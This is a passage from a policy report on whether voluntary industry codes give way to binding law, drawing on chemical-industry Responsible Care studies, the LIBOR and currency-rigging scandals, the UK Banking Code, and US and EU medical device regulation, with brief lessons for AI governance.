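Both pollution studies weighted chemicals by how poisonous they were. King and Lenox also compared each plant's releases with the amount expected for its size and type of product. In their simpler analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members by 0.045 points a year, on a scale where companies typically differed by about 0.8 points. The gap was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for permanent differences between companies, but this analysis relied on only the few companies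 that joined or left during the period, so it was a weak test. The results give no sign that the code reduced pollution, and only limited evidence that it made pollution worse.

Companies chose whether to join, which could distort any comparison between members and non-members. Nash, in a chapter for the National Academies, notes that trade associations impose environmental codes in industries that the public already distrusts. King and Lenox similarly found that larger, better-known and dirtier chemical companies were more likely to be members. A dirty company may join because it needs the most help, or because membership makes it look no worse than its competitors. If it then pollutes more than a clean company outside the programme, the code may not be the cause.

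Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to remove this bias by using factors that influenced membership but should not directly affect a plant's pollution, such as whether its owner had belonged to the trade association before the code existed. The estimated increase of 15.9% is large, since pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year. The estimate is reliable only if long-standing members did not differ from other companies in some unmeasured way that also affected pollution.

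In the accident study, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used a similar method. They predicted membership from regulators' pressure on companies over pollution, and assumed that this pressure did not affect accidents in any other way. That is questionable, because a company that replaces leaky equipment to satisfy a pollution inspector may prevent accidents too. With this method, they estimated that the programme prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year. When they instead matched members with non-members that had similar recorded characteristics, the estimate fell to 0.66. The smaller estimate does not depend on the assumption about pollution pressure, and a reduction of that size would still save about $180 million a year.

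These opposite results may arise because an explosion destroys a company's own property and makes the news, which gives managers strong reasons to use any advice that prevents one, while routine pollution mainly harms other people. A voluntary code may therefore work better for failures that hurt the company responsible. If so, there would be more reason to trust frontier AI companies' voluntary measures against the theft of their models than against harm to strangers.

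None of these comparisons directly tests the threat of law, because a new pollution law would have covered members and non-members alike. King and Lenox found that non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by only about two. They suggested that the programme might have drawn outside attention to the companies that had not joined. Non-members may also have been responding to the newly published pollution data or to the fear of a law, so the threat could have worked across the industry even though the code did not.

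King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body backed by a government regulator. The institute twice revealed its assessment of a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox concluded that codes may need penalties from "informed outsiders". Responsible Care moved in this direction in 2005, when it made independent certification compulsory, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. The poor pollution results therefore come from an earlier and weaker version of the programme.

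### Promises under threat

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when companies keep their promises to police themselves, based on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to do so when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions.

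The last finding does not necessarily contradict Maxwell and his co-authors, who found less pollution where the threat of regulation was probably greater, because the two studies measured different threats. Maxwell and his co-authors studied the threat of new rules that might cover everyone in a state, while Short and Toffel studied the threat of sanctions against particular facilities under an existing law. A facility that faced no explicit threat still had to obey the Clean Air Act, so Short and Toffel's result is poor evidence that guidelines work without any law behind them.

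Short and Toffel's own explanation is that managers who volunteer may feel responsible for keeping their word, while managers who promise under pressure may see the promise as a way to get regulators to leave them alone. This fits Braithwaite's observation that people resist regulators who treat them as crooks. Inspection may work differently from an explicit threat because it shows regulators whether a company has kept its promise without accusing it of anything. An honest company also has less reason to fear that competitors will undercut it by cheating if inspectors watch them too.

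Selection could produce the same pattern even if threats improve conduct. Suppose that 20 out of 100 companies want to cut their pollution. Without a threat, only those 20 promise to police themselves, and 18 keep the promise. If a regulator threatens all 100, another 40 make the promise to placate it, and 10 of them keep it. The share of companies that keep their promises falls from 90% to 47%, but the number that cut their pollution rises from 18 to 28. A government that wants less pollution should prefer the second outcome.

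Regulators also choose whom to threaten. If they mostly threaten companies they already suspect, those companies will probably break more promises whatever the regulator does. Assigning inspections and warnings at random would show the effect of threats more clearly, because the threatened companies would start out similar to the rest.

The case for inspection is stronger than the case against threats. Short and Toffel found that companies were more likely to follow through on commitments to regulate themselves when they were under heavy surveillance, and the nuclear industry had both its own code and a regulator that could investigate its members. Reputational pressure also depends on information, since investors and neighbours could not respond to toxic releases until the government published them. Japanese officials lacked this advantage under the AI Promotion Act.

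Short and Toffel found that facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through on commitments to self-regulate. strategy+business' *The Benefit of Self-Regulation Policies* reports a similar result from their earlier working paper, that self-policing helped companies with good records but was unlikely to help those with bad ones. This is a serious problem for voluntary codes, because the companies with the most to gain from appearing to regulate themselves may be the least likely to do it. Responsible Care, for example, disproportionately attracted dirtier companies.

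## Financial conduct codes: scandals that led to law and scandals that did not

Britain once left three areas of banking largely to voluntary or industry-run rules: the LIBOR interest rate benchmark, the treatment of ordinary customers, and currency trading. A scandal brought LIBOR under binding regulation in 2013. Regulators had already replaced the customer code with binding rules in 2009, though no single scandal prompted the change. After banks were caught rigging currency rates too, the authorities fined them under existing law and then backed a new voluntary code.

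### How false submissions moved LIBOR

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was an estimate of what large banks paid to borrow from one another. The British Bankers' Association (BBA), a trade group, ran it. Lenders used it to set interest on mortgages and business loans, and traders used it in derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate). HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012) put the value of contracts that referred to LIBOR at $300 trillion or more.

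The *Final Notice* (2012) in which the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's main financial regulator, fined Barclays describes how the benchmark interest rate LIBOR was set each day. Panels of banks submitted rates in ten currencies for 15 lengths of loan. Each bank gave its own judgement of the rate at which it could borrow just before 11 a.m., and did not have to report real loans. The US dollar panel had 16 banks until February 2011. Thomson Reuters calculated the dollar rate by dropping the four highest and four lowest submissions and averaging the other eight.

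Averaging only the middle eight of 16 submissions stopped one absurd number from moving the rate far, but a false submission could still move it a little. Suppose the honest submissions are 5.01%, 5.02% and so on up to 5.16%. The middle eight run from 5.05% to 5.12%, and their average is 5.085%. Now the bank that should submit 5.12% submits 5.00% instead. That figure is too low to be included in the average, but the middle eight now run from 5.04% to 5.11%, which lowers LIBOR by one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) to 5.075%.

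Barclays traders understood this, and two of them asked for submissions extreme enough to get the bank "kicked out" of the average. In March 2006, one of these traders wrote that his desk had about 80 billion that depended on a single day's three-month dollar rate. A change of one basis point on $80 billion for three months is worth about $2 million.

The FSA counted at least 173 requests from traders for particular US dollar submissions between January 2005 and May 2009. It checked 111 requests, and in about 70% Barclays' submission was consistent with what the trader wanted. Some would have matched by chance, but the emails are harder to attribute to chance. One Barclays employee told a trader, "I am going 90 altho 91 is what I should be posting."

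Barclays also wanted to avoid bad publicity. During the financial crisis, a high submission suggested that a bank was struggling to borrow, so from September 2007 to May 2009 Barclays managers told staff to lower the bank's submissions. Regulators called this practice "lowballing".

### Four years of warnings

Officials heard about lowballing early. The FSA's auditors later searched 17 million records and found 74 sets of communications from 2007 to 2009 that could have alerted the regulator, according to the FSA's *Internal Audit report* (2013). Twenty-six of these referred directly to lowballing, most of them from April to June 2008.

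American officials knew too. On 11 April 2008 a Barclays employee told an analyst at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that Barclays was underreporting its rate and that he thought other banks were doing the same. Analysts passed this on to senior US officials the same day, according to the New York Fed's *Explanatory Note*. The first press report followed five days later. On 1 June Timothy Geithner, the New York Fed's president, sent the governor of the Bank of England recommendations, including internal and external audits of banks' submissions.

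By the middle of 2008, the authorities suspected a problem and had a plausible remedy, but they left reform to the BBA, which was already reviewing its own benchmark. The Bank of England later defended this decision in *Further information and correspondence in relation to the BBA Libor Review* (2012). It argued that because LIBOR was a private arrangement outside financial regulation, public authorities should not determine the review's outcome, although they did try to influence it. The BBA finished the review in December 2008 with some changes to governance. It did not conclude whether any bank had lowballed, and no bank lost its place on a panel.

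The FSA then cited the industry's review as a reason for other regulators not to intervene. In November 2008 the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), which enforced competition and consumer law, told the FSA it was thinking of looking at LIBOR. An FSA director replied that regulatory intervention was unlikely to be needed, "given the recent changes that the BBA has made". In January 2009 the FSA's chief executive added that announcing an investigation might threaten financial stability. By then the FSA was already helping the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) get information from banks about possible lowballing.

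Nobody in authority yet knew about the traders' requests, which were the more serious misconduct. The auditors read 97,000 FSA documents and found no mention of the requests. The FSA (2013) said in its response to the audit that the evidence emerged as a by-product, after the CFTC and FSA made banks search their emails for signs of lowballing.

On 27 June 2012 the FSA announced a £59.5 million fine on Barclays, reduced from £85 million because the bank settled early. American regulators imposed larger penalties, with $200 million from the CFTC and $160 million from the Justice Department, according to the FSA's *Barclays fined £59.5 million for significant failings in relation to LIBOR*. IBTimes UK's *Libor Fixing Scandal* reported that UBS later paid £940 million and Royal Bank of Scotland £390 million.

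About 50 months passed between the first press report and the Barclays settlement. Some of this delay was hard to avoid, because investigators had to collect and read years of messages. The FSA was also trying to keep banks from collapsing. Its auditors thought that asking individual banks about their submissions in spring 2008 might have ended the investigations only several months sooner. But Parliament could have regulated the benchmark without proof that a particular bank had cheated, because contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars depended on unchecked estimates.

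### Nine months to a law

After the settlement, the government asked Martin Wheatley, a managing director of the FSA, to review LIBOR. He published a discussion paper on 10 August, took comments for four weeks, and delivered his final report in September. A Treasury minister, Greg Clark, said that "the self-regulation of LIBOR has failed", according to HM Treasury's *Independent review into LIBOR published*. The government accepted all of Wheatley's recommendations in October, and regulation began on 1 April 2013, nine months after the settlement.

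Under the new law, banks that submitted rates for LIBOR and the organisation that ran it needed the regulator's authorisation, and the managers responsible needed its approval. Parliament also criminalised making misleading statements to manipulate a benchmark. It let the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which replaced the FSA as conduct regulator that April, require banks to contribute to LIBOR.

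The government was fortunate that a bill to reorganise financial regulation was already before the House of Lords. Supporters of the American drug law of 1938 had a similar advantage. FSA officials had already recommended LIBOR reforms to the Treasury and the Bank of England in October 2011, but the scandal probably explains why ministers adopted such extensive reforms so quickly. The duties they chose address failures that the investigators had found.

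Regulation could make banks more careful, but they had largely stopped making the loans LIBOR was meant to measure, which were unsecured loans to one another lasting months. Wheatley recommended dropping the rates with too few transactions behind them, but he thought that replacing LIBOR altogether would risk financial instability and mass litigation. In July 2017 the FCA's head, Andrew Bailey, said that for one combination of currency and loan length, the panel banks had made only 15 suitable transactions in 2016. He added that the FCA would not compel banks to keep submitting estimates after 2021. Most LIBOR rates ended in December 2021, and the US dollar panel closed in June 2023. The last "synthetic" rates, which used a formula in place of banks' estimates, ended in September 2024.

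### The Banking Code: binding rules without a scandal

The Banking Code, first written in 1992, set out how banks should treat personal customers when opening accounts, changing interest rates or handling complaints. A companion code covered small businesses. From 1999 the Banking Code Standards Board monitored compliance. It could criticise a bank in public but could not fine it.

In November 2008 the FSA proposed to replace most of this system with binding rules. *FSA may regulate bank behaviour* (BBC News, 2008) reported that the FSA considered the code's scope "broadly correct" and thought the board enforced it effectively. But the board had no power to fine and attracted little media attention, so banks had less to fear from it. *Retail banking*, a summary by the law firm CMS, lists other reasons, including the lack of a strong overall duty of fairness and confusion over which of four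 bodies was responsible for what.

The Financial Services Consumer Panel, which advised the FSA on consumers' interests, was harsher. In *Regulating Retail Banking Conduct of Business*, it objected that the code's sponsors had the final say over its content. The sponsors had rejected a principle of fairness, a ban on refusing credit purely because of a customer's age, and a requirement to warn savers before a bonus interest rate ended. If an industry can veto improvements to its own code, good compliance with that code is weak evidence that it treats customers well.

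No particular failure seems to have caused the change. The FSA (2008) named none when it announced its proposal, and emphasised that retail banking was changing quickly. The FSA was about to become responsible for payments under an EU directive that took effect in November 2009. According to the Birmingham Post's *Regulation plans for way banks treat customers*, it considered it "increasingly anomalous" not to regulate the rest of the relationship between banks and their customers.

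Complaints about bank accounts were rising, customers were fighting overdraft charges in court, and banks had widely mis-sold payment protection insurance, which was supposed to cover loan repayments if a borrower fell ill or lost a job. The government had also rescued several large banks only weeks before the proposal, which would have weakened the industry's case for regulating itself. The directive explains the date of the new rules better than these problems do, but the problems help explain why the FSA went further than the directive required.

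The FSA took only 12 months to go from a proposal to binding rules on 1 November 2009. It already regulated deposit-taking and could write conduct rules for it, but had mostly left conduct to the code. This was in effect a reserve power, though nobody had enacted it as one.

The limits of that power also determined what stayed voluntary. The FSA's new rules left out overdrafts and credit cards because the OFT was responsible for them. The industry introduced a voluntary Lending Code on the day the binding rules began (DMH Stallard, *BBA publishes update on new Lending Code*, 2009). Overdraft charges were one of customers' main grievances, so this division reflected the regulators' powers more than where customers were suffering most. The FCA did not ban fixed fees for unarranged overdrafts until April 2020.

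### Foreign exchange: large fines and a voluntary code

Many investment funds value their foreign assets using an exchange rate calculated from trades made around 4 p.m. London time. Traders at rival banks used chat rooms to share information about their clients' orders, then coordinated their own trades to move this rate in their favour. In November 2014 the FCA fined five banks £1.1 billion for failing to control their currency trading between January 2008 and October 2013. Some of the misconduct therefore took place after the Barclays settlement, when large banks already knew they could be penalised for rigging a benchmark.

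Much of this trading was "spot" trading, an exchange of currencies for almost immediate delivery, which Britain did not regulate as a separate activity. The authorities still had several laws to use:

- **The FCA's general principles.** These required banks to control their affairs responsibly, and the FCA could apply them even to some activities that it did not specifically regulate. The FSA had fined Barclays over LIBOR in the same way.
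- **Competition law.** Four banks pleaded guilty in the United States in 2015 to conspiring to manipulate currency prices. The European Commission fined five banks more than €1 billion in 2019.
- **Benchmark law.** In April 2015 Britain extended the regime it had created for LIBOR to seven more benchmarks, including the 4 p.m. exchange rate.

The currency scandal led to some new binding rules for the benchmark, but not for most spot trading. Ministers could extend the LIBOR regime without a new Act because Parliament had allowed other benchmarks to be added, as the Wheatley Review had suggested.

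For everything else, central banks and traders wrote the FX Global Code, which covers subjects such as confidentiality, conflicts of interest and how dealers should handle orders. According to FX Markets' *More than 100 participants commit to FX Global Code*, the final version appeared on 25 May 2017, and firms had 12 months to commit to it voluntarily. A firm commits by signing a public statement, which creates no new legal duty, and nobody has to audit the firm's compliance.

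The code nevertheless has some legal weight in Britain. Bank staff must observe proper standards of market conduct, and in 2019 the FCA formally recognised the code as describing those standards for currency markets. A trader who ignores it may struggle to show that he met his legal duty. The EU's disinformation code works in a similar way under the Digital Services Act.

The recent rise in the number of signatories overstates new support for the code. The Global Foreign Exchange Committee, which maintains the code, counted 1,388 statements of commitment in December 2025 and 1,549 in June 2026. GFXC (2025) recorded 44 new statements that year. But GFXC (2026) attributed 120 of the additional entries to the inclusion of Indonesia's national register, and only 18 entries were new in 2026. Markets Media reported that the committee's chair admitted in late 2024 that the code needed more support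 from the "buy side", meaning investors and companies that buy currency from dealers. The next full review is due in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *GFXC Updates on Adherence, Settlement and Lines Up Next Review*).

### How the three cases score

| Test | LIBOR | Banking Code | Foreign exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the voluntary rules change conduct? | Clearly not enough: Barclays ignored the BBA's definition for years | Probably somewhat, though banks blocked stronger rules | Unknown: signatures do not measure conduct |
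| Did the trigger fire when it should have? | No: officials had direct warnings by spring 2008 | There was no trigger; the FSA acted when an EU deadline approached | There is no stated trigger for replacing the code with law |
| Did law follow in time? | No, although it came quickly after the settlement | Quickly after the proposal, but late for customers with old complaints | Existing law applied at once, but only after years of rigging |
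| Did the law reduce harm? | Probably, by an unknown amount | Unclear | Unclear |

The last test is hard to apply even to LIBOR. No comparable manipulation of it has come to light since 2013, but banks had just paid enormous fines, prosecutors were charging traders, and the benchmark was being phased out. In the currency scandal, a rough comparison, the misconduct described in the FCA's notices ended in October 2013, just as the FCA was opening its formal investigation and 18 months before the 4 p.m. rate came under benchmark law. This suggests that investigations and the prospect of fines can stop rigging before a new statute does, although the FCA may simply not have looked at later conduct.

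The best evidence on the Banking Code would come from comparing complaints about deposits, which came under binding rules, with similar complaints about lending, which mostly did not. Complaint totals alone would be misleading because the financial crisis pushed far more borrowers into difficulty.

The currency code is the hardest of the three to assess because, as with Responsible Care, firms choose whether to join. A study could measure how the prices and order handling that clients receive change after a dealer signs, and compare this with dealers that never signed.

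### What made it possible to move to law

The traders' emails and chat messages mattered most, because without them the worst LIBOR misconduct might never have become public. Regulators were not looking for it, and the people involved had no reason to confess. The Barclays traders also made requests out loud, which left no record, so the count of 173 requests is a minimum. The written messages were useful only because regulators could force banks to search for them.

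LIBOR's design also helped, because the panel banks were few and publicly known, and their individual submissions were published every day. Journalists could therefore question the rates in April 2008 without confidential information. Messages in the chat rooms similarly showed which banks' traders had colluded over currencies.

**A standing regulator was necessary, but it could still miss misconduct outside its mandate.** The FSA already supervised the banks, had investigators, and cooperated with its American counterparts. But its auditors concluded that it had looked at LIBOR too narrowly, partly because submitting rates was not a regulated activity. In markets covered by its market abuse rules, the FSA held more than 10 billion transaction reports and used software to look for suspicious trades. It did not monitor LIBOR in a similar way because it had no mandate to do so.

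Closer supervision might not have been enough. The FSA's managers pointed out that catching the traders in real time could have required supervisors in several dealing rooms at once. Adair Turner, the FSA's chairman, suggested in an FSA statement that whistleblowing, accountable senior managers and stricter self-reporting might work better. Nursing home inspectors reached a similar conclusion about tips from staff.

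**Existing powers shortened all of these cases.** The FSA used its general principles to punish Barclays for misconduct in an activity that no specific rule covered, and its rule-making powers to replace the Banking Code without a new Act. But it could not prosecute people for manipulating LIBOR. The Serious Fraud Office relied on the older offence of conspiracy to defraud, and in July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed two traders' convictions because the judges had misdirected the juries. Some people who responded to Wheatley had argued that a new offence would overlap with fraud law. The quashed convictions make his case for a specific offence look stronger, although a jury would still have to decide whether a submission was false.

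**Compensation made delay more tolerable.** Rigged rates cost people money, which a bank can repay years later. Fifteen banks agreed to pay about $2.3 billion to settle an American lawsuit over currency rigging, and British banks eventually repaid more than £38 billion for payment protection insurance. Financial losses can still be hard to trace, since an artificially low LIBOR hurts lenders but helps borrowers. But waiting four years to regulate a benchmark does much less lasting damage than waiting four years to deal with a product that kills people. Finance therefore makes the strategy of waiting for an incident look better than it would where the harm is irreversible.

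### Are laws passed after a crisis any good?

A law passed after a scandal may be a bad one. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argued in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005) that this was true of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. She examined several of the act's main requirements, including a ban on auditors selling many other services to the companies they audit. Most of the studies she reviewed gave little reason to expect these rules to prevent fraud. She argued that reformers had been promoting many of the ideas for years and that Congress adopted them in a hurry, with little debate about whether they would work.

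Romano later extended the argument to financial regulation in general in *Regulating in the Dark* (2012). She argued that after a crisis, legislators act before anyone knows what caused it, adopt whatever proposals are available, and pass laws that are very hard to repeal. She wanted such laws to expire after several years unless legislators renewed them, and regulators to have the power to waive rules that did not work.

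John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, replied in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that without a crisis there may be no reform. Banks are well organised and lobby constantly. Investors and taxpayers are numerous and scattered, and each has too little at stake to fight back. A crisis briefly makes them angry enough to win. Afterwards the public loses interest and the industry gets the rules weakened, a cycle Coffee called the "regulatory sine curve". An expiry date would give the industry another chance to defeat a law when few people were paying attention.

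The LIBOR case supports Coffee's argument about politics. In June 2008 the Bank of England had Geithner's proposal for audits, but the authorities settled for a review by the British Bankers' Association. Four years later, a public scandal led to a law in nine months. By then, however, regulators also knew that traders had manipulated the rate. Ministers therefore had better evidence as well as angrier voters, and the case doesn't show how much each contributed to the law.

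Romano's criticism fits LIBOR less well. Wheatley had to work quickly, but he could use evidence that investigators had spent years gathering before the public heard about the scandal. Congress had much less time to learn what had gone wrong at Enron. A scandal that begins with the findings of an investigation may therefore produce better law than one that begins with a sudden collapse, although the long investigation also left LIBOR unregulated for several more years.

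Wheatley was at least partly wrong to repair LIBOR, since regulators later had to spend years helping the financial system abandon it. Romano might see this as a typical error of a rushed review, but the reforms did not stop regulators from changing course. They used the extra time to develop alternatives, and Parliament passed another law in 2021 to help the FCA wind LIBOR down. That law passed without a new scandal, but Coffee's theory is about reforms that the industry opposes, and the banks wanted an orderly end to LIBOR as much as regulators did.

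The currency scandal does not fit neatly with either Coffee's view or Romano's. Public anger and billions in fines gave governments an opportunity to regulate spot trading, but they mostly did not take it. Coffee's theory allows for this, because a crisis makes reform possible but does not guarantee it. Romano could call it sensible restraint, because existing law was strong enough to punish the banks. Whether she would be right depends on how dealers have behaved since 2017, which cannot be judged from the number of signatures.

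The Banking Code suggests a way around the dispute. The FSA wrote binding rules after a public consultation, without waiting for a scandal or asking Parliament to rush through a law. It could do so because Parliament had given it the necessary powers in 2000, eight years before the FSA proposed to use them.

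## Medical devices: patient harm, guidance and binding rules

Waiting for an incident before acting is harder to justify for medical devices than for finance, because the harm is often irreversible. In 1976, the United States gave its regulator broad power to check devices before sale, after a contraceptive had injured thousands of women. The European Union tightened an existing law after a French company sold fraudulent breast implants. In 2022, the US Congress turned voluntary guidance on cybersecurity into a legal duty, although no hacker was known to have hurt a patient through a device.

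### Approval, monitoring and recall

To get approval to sell a device, the manufacturer has to show a regulator or an independent certifier that the device is safe enough to use. Monitoring begins once patients have the device, with manufacturers and hospitals reporting deaths, injuries and malfunctions. If someone finds a problem, a recall removes the device from use or corrects it.

A trial before sale can easily miss a rare danger, and monitoring after sale can detect it only once patients have been hurt. If a device seriously injures one patient in 2,000, a trial with 300 patients has only about a 14% chance of including any injury. Once 20,000 patients have the device, it will have injured about ten of them, and a regulator that receives the reports may notice a pattern.

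Recalls work best for products that are still on the shelf. Removing an implant requires surgery, which may be riskier than leaving it in, so after a recall doctors often just stop implanting the device and monitor existing patients more closely. A recall is easier when software can fix the fault. In 2017 Abbott recalled about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States because hackers could have changed their settings, and clinics fixed them with an update that took a few minutes. This remedy does not exist for an AI model once other people have downloaded it.

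### The United States: most of the law came before the scandal

The drug law that Congress passed in 1938, after the sulfanilamide deaths, required a safety review for new drugs but not for new devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could act against a device only after it went on sale, and then had to prove its case in court. The Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare's *Medical Device Amendments of 1975* (1975) describes the Relaxicisor, a slimming machine that sent electric shocks through the muscles. The FDA needed five years and about half a million dollars to get it off the market.

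In 1962, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to require approval for medical devices as well as drugs. But Congress was responding to the thalidomide disaster, so it passed only the drug bill and promised to deal with devices the following year. The device law took 14 years, as Peter Barton Hutt, the FDA's chief counsel from 1971 to 1975, recalled in the Institute of Medicine's *Legislative History of the Medical Device Amendments of 1976* (2010). Besides speeding up legislation, a disaster can evidently delay it by drawing legislators' attention to a related problem.

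The Supreme Court revived the issue in 1969 when it ruled that a laboratory disc for testing bacteria against antibiotics was legally a drug, even though the disc never touched a patient. Unless Congress passed a device law, the FDA would regulate more and more devices as drugs. President Richard Nixon's administration asked a committee under Theodore Cooper, who ran the government's heart research institute, to study the problem.

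The Cooper Committee searched the medical literature and found about 10,000 injuries from devices, 731 of them fatal. Heart valves accounted for 512 of the deaths. Contraceptive intrauterine devices (IUDs) accounted for ten deaths and about 8,000 injuries. In September 1970 the committee proposed three classes of device. The riskiest would need review before sale, others would have to meet set standards, and the rest would be exempt from both. A House subcommittee introduced a bill a month later.

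#### The Dalkon Shield

The Dalkon Shield, a new IUD, went on sale in January 1971, four months after the Cooper Committee had reported thousands of injuries from IUDs. Its tail string could carry bacteria into the womb, and the resulting infections were especially dangerous for women who became pregnant while wearing it. A quality supervisor noticed in 1971 that the string drew up water and suggested sealing its ends, but managers at the manufacturer, A.H. Robins, thought this would cost too much.

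The FDA treated some IUDs that contained metals as drugs, which needed approval. The Dalkon Shield contained copper, but its maker, A.H. Robins, maintained that the copper served only to make the device show up on X-rays. About two million American women used the Shield.

Robins suspended American sales in June 1974 at the FDA's urging, the same month that the company's medical director acknowledged four deaths in a letter to a medical journal. It kept selling the Shield abroad, where doctors fitted it as late as 1980. The voluntary suspension therefore did little to protect women outside the United States.

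Congress had already done much of the work on a device law when American sales stopped. The Senate had passed a bill four months earlier, on 1 February 1974. After a hearing on the Shield in January 1975, the Senate committee put forward an identical bill. FDA officials had also listed about 8,000 devices on the market and set up panels to classify them, although Hutt acknowledged that no law had authorised this. Manufacturers were not blocking the bill, and all twenty witnesses at the 1973 Senate hearings, including several from industry, agreed that some device law was necessary.

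The dangers of IUDs in general were publicly known before the Shield scandal and may have influenced the bill. An army doctor told the senators in 1973 that he could make an IUD out of a paperclip and start inserting it in women without informing the FDA. The Nixon administration wanted to require review before sale only for devices used in life-threatening situations, which would probably have excluded contraceptives. The committee rejected this limit because other devices could also cause serious harm.

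The Shield probably affected the timing of the law more than its content. In *Fifty Years of the Medical Device Amendments*, Tarver (2026), the head of the FDA's device centre, says concern about the Shield spurred interest in legislation. The House passed its bill by 362 votes to 32 in March 1976, and President Gerald Ford signed the Medical Device Amendments in May. The final text changed after the scandal, and *Left To Our Own Devices, What Did We Get Wrong?* (O'Reilly, 2019) describes negotiations among its drafters that began in 1975. But the central idea of three classes based on risk dates from 1970.

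#### What the 1976 law left out

Witnesses told the Senate in 1975 that a device law could have prevented many of the deaths from the Dalkon Shield. This is plausible, because the evidence for the device was poor. Its co-inventor's published study of 640 women, who used the Shield for about five months on average, greatly understated the pregnancy rate. A competent reviewer might have rejected the study or asked about the device's string. But even an honest trial of that size could have missed the rare, deadly infections, so monitoring mattered too.

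The FDA was slow to set up that monitoring. It did not publish a rule requiring manufacturers to report problems until September 1984, according to an FDA timeline. In 1986 congressional auditors found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the agency. The rule applied to manufacturers and importers, but hospitals often saw the problems first. In 1990 Congress required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries, and gave the FDA the power to order recalls.

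The approval system also had a gap, because a company could avoid full approval by showing that its product was "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. According to O'Reilly, the drafters meant this to be temporary. But Congress set no deadline for the FDA to review the high-risk devices already on sale in 1976, because the agency had been unable to meet the deadlines in earlier laws. In 2009, congressional auditors found that the FDA was still letting some high-risk devices avoid full approval this way.

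### Europe: fraud under a law that was already binding

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone in its approved design. The French regulator inspected PIP's factory in March 2010, after a rise in reported ruptures, and took the implants off the market. An estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide received the implants, including about 30,000 in France and 47,000 in Britain. A British government review found that the implants were roughly twice as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no evidence that the silicone posed a long-term threat to health.

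#### What the certifier missed

No government agency had approved the implants before sale. In the EU, organisations called notified bodies certify the riskier devices, and the manufacturer chooses which one to hire. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German company, which visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, according to a 2017 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice. TÜV Rheinland never inspected the implants or PIP's business records, which would have shown that PIP was buying too little medical silicone for the number of implants it sold.

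The court ruled that EU law did not generally require notified bodies to make surprise visits or test products, although they had to investigate if they saw signs of a problem. TÜV Rheinland argued, correctly, that PIP had deceived it, and a French court sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison for fraud. But manufacturers can easily deceive inspectors who rely on announced visits, and a certifier that depends on manufacturers for business has little incentive to be stricter than its competitors.

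PIP had committed fraud in breach of binding law. European governments were therefore tightening existing law that had failed to stop the fraud, rather than moving from guidelines to law.

#### A quick repair and a slow replacement

In September 2013 the European Commission adopted two measures on certification. In a non-binding recommendation, it asked notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every three years and to test samples of their products. A binding regulation adopted the same day required national authorities to supervise notified bodies more strictly, with help from the Commission and other countries. Together, the measures addressed the main failure in the PIP case within about three and a half years.

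The larger reform took much longer. The Commission had consulted on replacing the device directives in 2008, two years before the scandal, and proposed new legislation in September 2012. The EU adopted the Medical Device Regulation in April 2017. It was due to apply from May 2020, but the pandemic delayed it until 26 May 2021.

The regulation makes surprise visits compulsory. It also requires more clinical evidence, but better trials of PIP's approved design would not have exposed the industrial silicone, because the implants the company sold did not follow that design. The requirement makes more sense as a response to other problems, such as the metal hip implants that DePuy recalled in 2010 after many failed early. PIP gave political momentum to a broad reform, much of which addressed different risks.

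Notified bodies could not keep up with the work, because very few had permission to certify devices under the new regulation when it took effect and devices already on sale needed new certificates. By October 2022 manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications and received only 1,990 certificates. Fearing shortages, the EU extended the deadlines for existing devices, subject to conditions, to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for others. Some devices can therefore stay on sale under old certificates until almost 19 years after France withdrew the PIP implants, although their manufacturers have had to follow the new monitoring rules since 2021.

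Regulators are also still building the EU's device database. Its first four parts became mandatory only on 28 May 2026, according to the Malta Medicines Authority's *MD EC Communication*, and the part that will collect incident reports was not among them.

### Did the European rules overshoot?

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2025) found that the EU's new medical device rules had strengthened safety requirements and oversight, but at disproportionate cost, especially for small companies and makers of niche devices. It also found that fewer devices were available. The Commission had limited data and could not fully quantify the costs and benefits.

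MedTech Europe's *Revision proposal is first step towards fixing Europe’s complex Medical Devices* (2025) blames the rules for certification bottlenecks and "unsustainable pressure" on small companies. MedTech Europe represents manufacturers, who would save money under lighter rules, but the complaint is also about patients. A device for a rare heart defect in newborns may sell only a few hundred units a year, so a new certificate can cost more than the manufacturer earns in profit from the device. If the manufacturer withdraws the device and there is no substitute, a rule meant to protect patients harms some of them. BioMed Europe (2025) pointed out that the EU had no special approval route for children's devices or devices that treat rare diseases.

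In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the EU's medical device rules. The plan would end the fixed five-year limit on certificates (Arnold & Porter, *From Complexity To Clarity*, 2025). The European Parliament's health committee kept most of the proposal (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*), and the full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026 (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026). National governments agreed on their position on 8 December (Chronicle.lu, *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO*, 2026).

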